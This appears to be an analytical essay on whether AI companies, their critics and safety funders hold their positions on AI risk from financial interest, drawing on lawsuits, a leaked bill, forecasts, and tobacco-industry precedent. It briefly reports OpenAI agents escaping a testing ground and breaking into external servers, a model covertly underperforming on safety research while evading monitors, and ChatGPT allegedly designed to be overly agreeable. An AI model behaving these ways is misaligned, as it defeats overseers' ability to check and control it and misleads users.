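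So the companies did not invent the fear. The surveys give less support to Coxon's claim that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, because a 10% chance of extinction with no date is a much weaker claim. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. He is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023 and left, as Alexander notes, to warn about AI, so Bengio is the better example of an outsider.

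Alexander next asks which came first, the belief or the interest. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation about the risk from superintelligence between Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known campaigner on the subject. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that companies might neglect safety in a race and that he hoped they would cooperate. He proposed much the same thing in September 2026.

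This is strong evidence that Amodei did not adopt the belief to raise Anthropic's share price. It doesn't show that he is right, or that money has had no effect on how he acts on the belief. The same kind of evidence is weaker for Altman. He wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he co-founded OpenAI later that year. By late 2023 he was saying that he didn't think people would go extinct, and his tone has since changed again. Perhaps he changed his mind twice, but his 2015 opinion is poor evidence of what he believed in September 2026.

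Some people have also lost money, or risked it, to give the warning. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills, for *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could gain if alarm did sell AI, but if he had been trying to profit from hype, he would have stayed at Anthropic for another two months. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them.

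Their decisions are good evidence that they were sincere, but much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed and kept their shares. Hubinger's reply is more useful there, since he still worked for Anthropic when he said publicly that it had no plan, which an employee hoping to reassure investors would not have said.

Finally, Alexander argues that if these plots were real, they would be incredibly dumb. This argument has some merit. A company that says publicly that its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, strict regulation and perhaps a ban, and it can seek weak rules far more easily by praising innovation, as most of the industry does. But companies sometimes adopt bad plans, and this one may have been less risky than it seems. Trump had dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax and shown little interest in regulating it, so an executive who asked Washington for tough rules in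 September 2026 was unlikely to get them soon.

### What the companies asked for

People who sincerely warn of a danger can still seek rules that favour them, because most dangers can be addressed in more than one way. The lawyer Preston Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, replied to Amodei's essay that one could as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its models for anyone to use. Few people worried about extinction would want that, but Byrne is right that believing in the danger does not commit anyone to the company's solution. Timothy Noah (2026) makes the same distinction in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calling Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but also warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

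The companies' record is mixed. Altman's 2023 proposal for licences is the best evidence for the accusation that they want to shut out rivals. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, including OpenAI. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The outside evaluators who test models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden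 some state laws. Anthropic said its wording on that point was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

We would expect a company trying to shut out rivals to propose an expensive licence, but this bill contains little that threatens a small competitor. It fits better with the worry of Wei's interviewees, that the industry would get weak rules. A cynic could find a selfish motive for either kind of bill, since a strict one could keep out rivals and a lax one could let the company avoid strict regulation. Comparing the bill with Anthropic's own warnings is more informative. Amodei had called the risks serious and asked for a slowdown, yet under his company's bill officials would have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent and then prove it in court.

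Anthropic may have wanted to keep control of its own releases, or it may have thought a stricter bill would fail under a president hostile to regulation. The text of the bill doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way readers have good reason to judge Anthropic's proposals more sceptically than its warnings. The company has also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). Because keeping that pledge could have been very expensive, doing so would have been better evidence of the company's sincerity than any essay.

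### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Executives raising money also gain if investors think AGI is close, and some of their forecasts have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks these predictions as missed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. But the anonymous site picks the most publicized predictions, had settled only five by September, and gives a forecast that was off by months the same mark as one that was off by decades.

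Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, measured how far forecasts of AI progress were off over 18 months. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Academics and other AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, expected even slower progress. Todd has some stake in this because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

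Forecasters who are not raising money for an AI company have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published after he left OpenAI, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the real pace at about 65% of the predicted one, and later at about 75%. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They have other interests, since their reputations are tied to that date and Kokotajlo left OpenAI with shares in it.

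Surveys of researchers have given much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. It warns that answers change with the wording of the question and that experts have no track record of forecasting AGI. In a 2025 survey cited in *AGI Hype*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither figure separates company researchers from academics, so we can't use them to test whether working for an AI company leads researchers to forecast earlier dates. Both surveys also predate the rapid progress of 2026.

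That progress has persuaded some people and not others. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which he wrote with Barnett and Besiroglu, defends the company against critics who say its work will destroy the world. In 2025 TechCrunch named Patel as an investor in Mechanize. Both men have money in the company, so that stake can't explain why their forecasts differ by about ten years.

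## Testing the claims that AI companies play danger down and that funders drive the safety movement

Other critics accuse AI companies of the opposite fault, hiding or minimizing the harm their products do. They often compare the companies to cigarette makers. The comparison is useful because the tobacco industry's private files eventually became public, so we know what kind of evidence showed that cigarette makers had done this.

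### What proved the case against tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War* the executives feared for the existence of their industry. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. For more than forty years the industry maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed.

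The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this the "Tobacco Strategy" in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which the blog Farnam Street summarizes. A company that uses it only has to keep the scientific argument going, not win it, because smokers and lawmakers who think the experts disagree have a reason to wait. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway found the same method in later disputes, including the one over global warming.

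Asking for more research is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since an honest company that had just read two alarming studies might have asked for it too. The cigarette makers lost in court because of evidence about what they knew. The American government sued them for fraud in 1999, and the trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of her decision in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). That opinion describes evidence that the companies privately acknowledged that smoking causes disease while publicly denying it.

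Kessler required evidence of each offence beyond the profit motive. The government also alleged that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less dangerous cigarettes. Anyone reasoning from profit alone would probably have believed that, but she found that the government had not proved it. Liggett, the smallest manufacturer, had much the same reason to lie as the others, yet it admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the government's lawyers.

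To show that a company plays danger down as the tobacco industry did, an accuser needs evidence that its people believed one thing about the harm while it told the public another. The accuser doesn't need a confession, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that a judge may infer an intent to deceive from circumstances, such as a run of company research that all points the same way. The court also accepted that a misleading half-truth can be fraud. But the accuser still has to establish what the company knew at the time.

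### Holding AI companies to the same standard

The lawsuits against OpenAI come closest to this standard, because the officials who brought them say that the company knew of dangers it did not disclose. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued it in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that the company misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. Florida had sued in June. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026), the state's attorney general said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings.

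A written warning that executives had read and suppressed would be the equivalent of the tobacco files, but for now its existence is only alleged. OpenAI replies, in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites earlier lawsuits by parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's death. Those parents may well be right, but their cases are better evidence that the chatbot did harm than that OpenAI knew it would.

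Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also quoted Altman, who had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. She presented this as callous, and perhaps it is. But Altman was publicly admitting that the technology does harm, which a cigarette executive following the Tobacco Strategy would not have done. His remark therefore counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI is hiding the harm.

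The attorneys general have interests of their own. They hold elected office, and states have already won $942 million from Meta with similar consumer protection claims. Those interests are a reason to wait for the documents, but they would not refute any evidence the documents contain.

In October 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground in July and broke into the servers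 of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said the reason he was given concerned how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

A company might fire critics either to silence them or to enforce an ordinary confidentiality rule, so the dismissals alone hardly favour either account. It would help to see the messages and to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. Even if the researchers are right about the motive, that would show that OpenAI punished dissent, not that it knew of a particular danger and denied it.

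Reports about OpenAI's economists are closer to the tobacco case because they concern research findings. In a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous people said that the company had become more guarded about publishing work on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in an internal message that the team was more or less acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI says it has only widened the team's scope.

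Cunningham's message is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because it was written at the time by someone in a position to know. But the evidence doesn't include a specific finding that the economists reached and the company held back. In April 2026, OpenAI's economists published a study that put 18% of American jobs at "relatively higher risk" of disappearing in the near term, though Morningstar presented it as an answer to gloomier forecasts. The study's publication shows that OpenAI wasn't hiding all its bad news, but the company might still have chosen to release only the mildest.

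OpenAI has also published findings that embarrass it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as making AI more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed this, and its researchers did not find the exact cause. Few customers want a model that secretly does poor work, which makes it harder to dismiss the paper as another advertisement for a powerful machine.

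This is good evidence against a general policy of hiding bad results, but weaker evidence against selective hiding. OpenAI might report strange behaviour by its models, which impresses some readers as well as alarming them, but keep quiet about job losses, which impress hardly anyone.

### Where the political money went

Political spending is easier to document. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

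The money came from two opposing networks, which Stan (2026) describes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

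Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million backing him. Sledge, using official records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

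These sums are good evidence of what the donors want from the law, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Brockman could think AI very dangerous and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. But paying to defeat the co-author of a safety law is better evidence of a donor's priorities than a speech in favour of regulation, because it costs money. Anyone who treats the industry as a single interested party also has to explain why the side asking for stronger rules spent nearly twice as much in that race.

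### The reverse of the tobacco strategy

Tobacco companies asked for more evidence of present harm. AI companies can hardly be following that example on the largest danger, since their chief executives have said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that they do the reverse, talking about future catastrophe so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

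Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call paused training. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

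Much of this has innocent explanations. The March letter, which neither Altman nor Amodei signed, asked every laboratory to pause together, and a company that stopped alone would have lost ground without slowing the others much. The Commission formally proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and plenty of European companies with no interest in extinction risk had been asking for lighter rules. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret meeting is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked. That concession is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

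The tobacco files again offer an example of better evidence. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company. The document showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements did not work but promoted them anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. A similar document from an AI company, in which executives privately dismissed the risk of extinction or discussed using it to distract Brussels, would greatly strengthen Kayser-Bril's argument.

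He is right that the two accusations are compatible. A company could exaggerate a distant danger that nobody can yet sue it over while minimizing a present danger that eight states have already sued over.

### The charge against the safety movement

Many people who warn about AI do not work for OpenAI or Anthropic, and their critics ask who pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI policy fellows in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal departments. Some worked for committees that were considering AI rules. Critics told Politico that the network was focusing lawmakers on speculative catastrophes and steering them towards rules that might benefit companies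 with ties to Open Philanthropy.

The attacks have since broadened. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

China might gain if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not. But to show that the warnings are a hoax, Trump would need evidence that someone acting for China started them or paid for them. Inferring a hoax from China's gain alone is like inferring from military contractors' profits that they were behind the attacks of 11 September. He would also have to explain why people were giving the same warning two decades ago, when China had almost no AI industry.

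Sacks's accusation has more evidence behind it, because much of the funding is on record. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, publishes its grants, which include about $5.6 million in 2016 for a centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute influential in Washington, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biological threats.

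Some of the connections are with the AI companies themselves. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky now works there. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longstanding donor to AI safety research, led its first large investment round. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, the movement's income will depend heavily on the price of Anthropic's shares.

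### Did the money create the belief?

The belief that AI is dangerous came before the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both writing about the dangers of superintelligence by 2003, and Open Philanthropy made its first substantial grants on the subject in 2015 and 2016. Russell was already warning about AI when he received his grant. In these cases, believers attracted the money. This is less reassuring about people who joined later, when graduates who worried about extinction could apply for fellowships and had more options than those who thought the worry silly.

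The two interests that critics attribute to these donors also partly conflict. Someone who runs a safety organization may need the public to stay worried, but someone who owns shares in Anthropic has reason to oppose a long pause in AI development. If those shares determined the movement's positions, we would expect its members to avoid opposing Anthropic. But some safety advocates criticized the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress as too weak, and others want every company, including Anthropic, to stop training more powerful models. Opposing Anthropic will become harder as more of the movement's income comes from the company's shares.

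Informed people without the interest are hard to find. Bengio is independent of the large AI companies, but Open Philanthropy was among the first backers of LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to build safer AI. Hinton is the better witness, since he made his career in universities and at Google. Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers are not wholly separate from the funders either, because AI Impacts, which runs them, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The researchers who answered had no such tie, but the wording of AI Impacts' questions affected their answers.

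Readers can check some claims without trusting the funder. Grace and her colleagues published their questions, so a sceptic could put different ones to a new sample. If a safety group reports that a model deceives its users under certain conditions, another laboratory can often run the same test. Nobody can check an estimated 10% chance of extinction in that way. Such an estimate depends on the judgement of the person making it, so it matters more who pays that person.

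The critics have funders too. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies and paid for the campaign against Bores. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and ABC News notes that Trump has struck deals with Silicon Valley firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. Critics on the left generally depend on other foundations. Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harm, launched her Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Dismissing opinions about AI because of their funding alone would rule out almost everyone in the debate.

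A more serious worry is that funding decides which questions people study. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed how this can happen in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). In their model, a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to favour its product. Those scientists publish more, newcomers copy the successful ones, and the field moves towards the company's view, even though nobody falsifies anything or changes their mind.

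A foundation that fears extinction could have the same effect without intending to. Suppose it pays fifty researchers to look for ways that AI might deceive its makers, and nobody pays anyone to look for reasons such deception might be rare. After ten years there will be a large literature on deception. Every paper in it may be honest, but a reader who judges the danger by the number of papers will overestimate it.

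People in the movement reply that they are correcting an imbalance, since companies spend vastly more on making AI powerful than anyone spends on making it safe. They can also point out that Open Philanthropy has paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two first prizes went to an essay that argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to a critique of a well-known argument that AI might suddenly escape control. A funder that only wanted agreement would not have chosen those winners. Still, the whole prize fund was less than half of one per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave to start CSET, and a young researcher deciding what to work on would almost certainly notice the difference.
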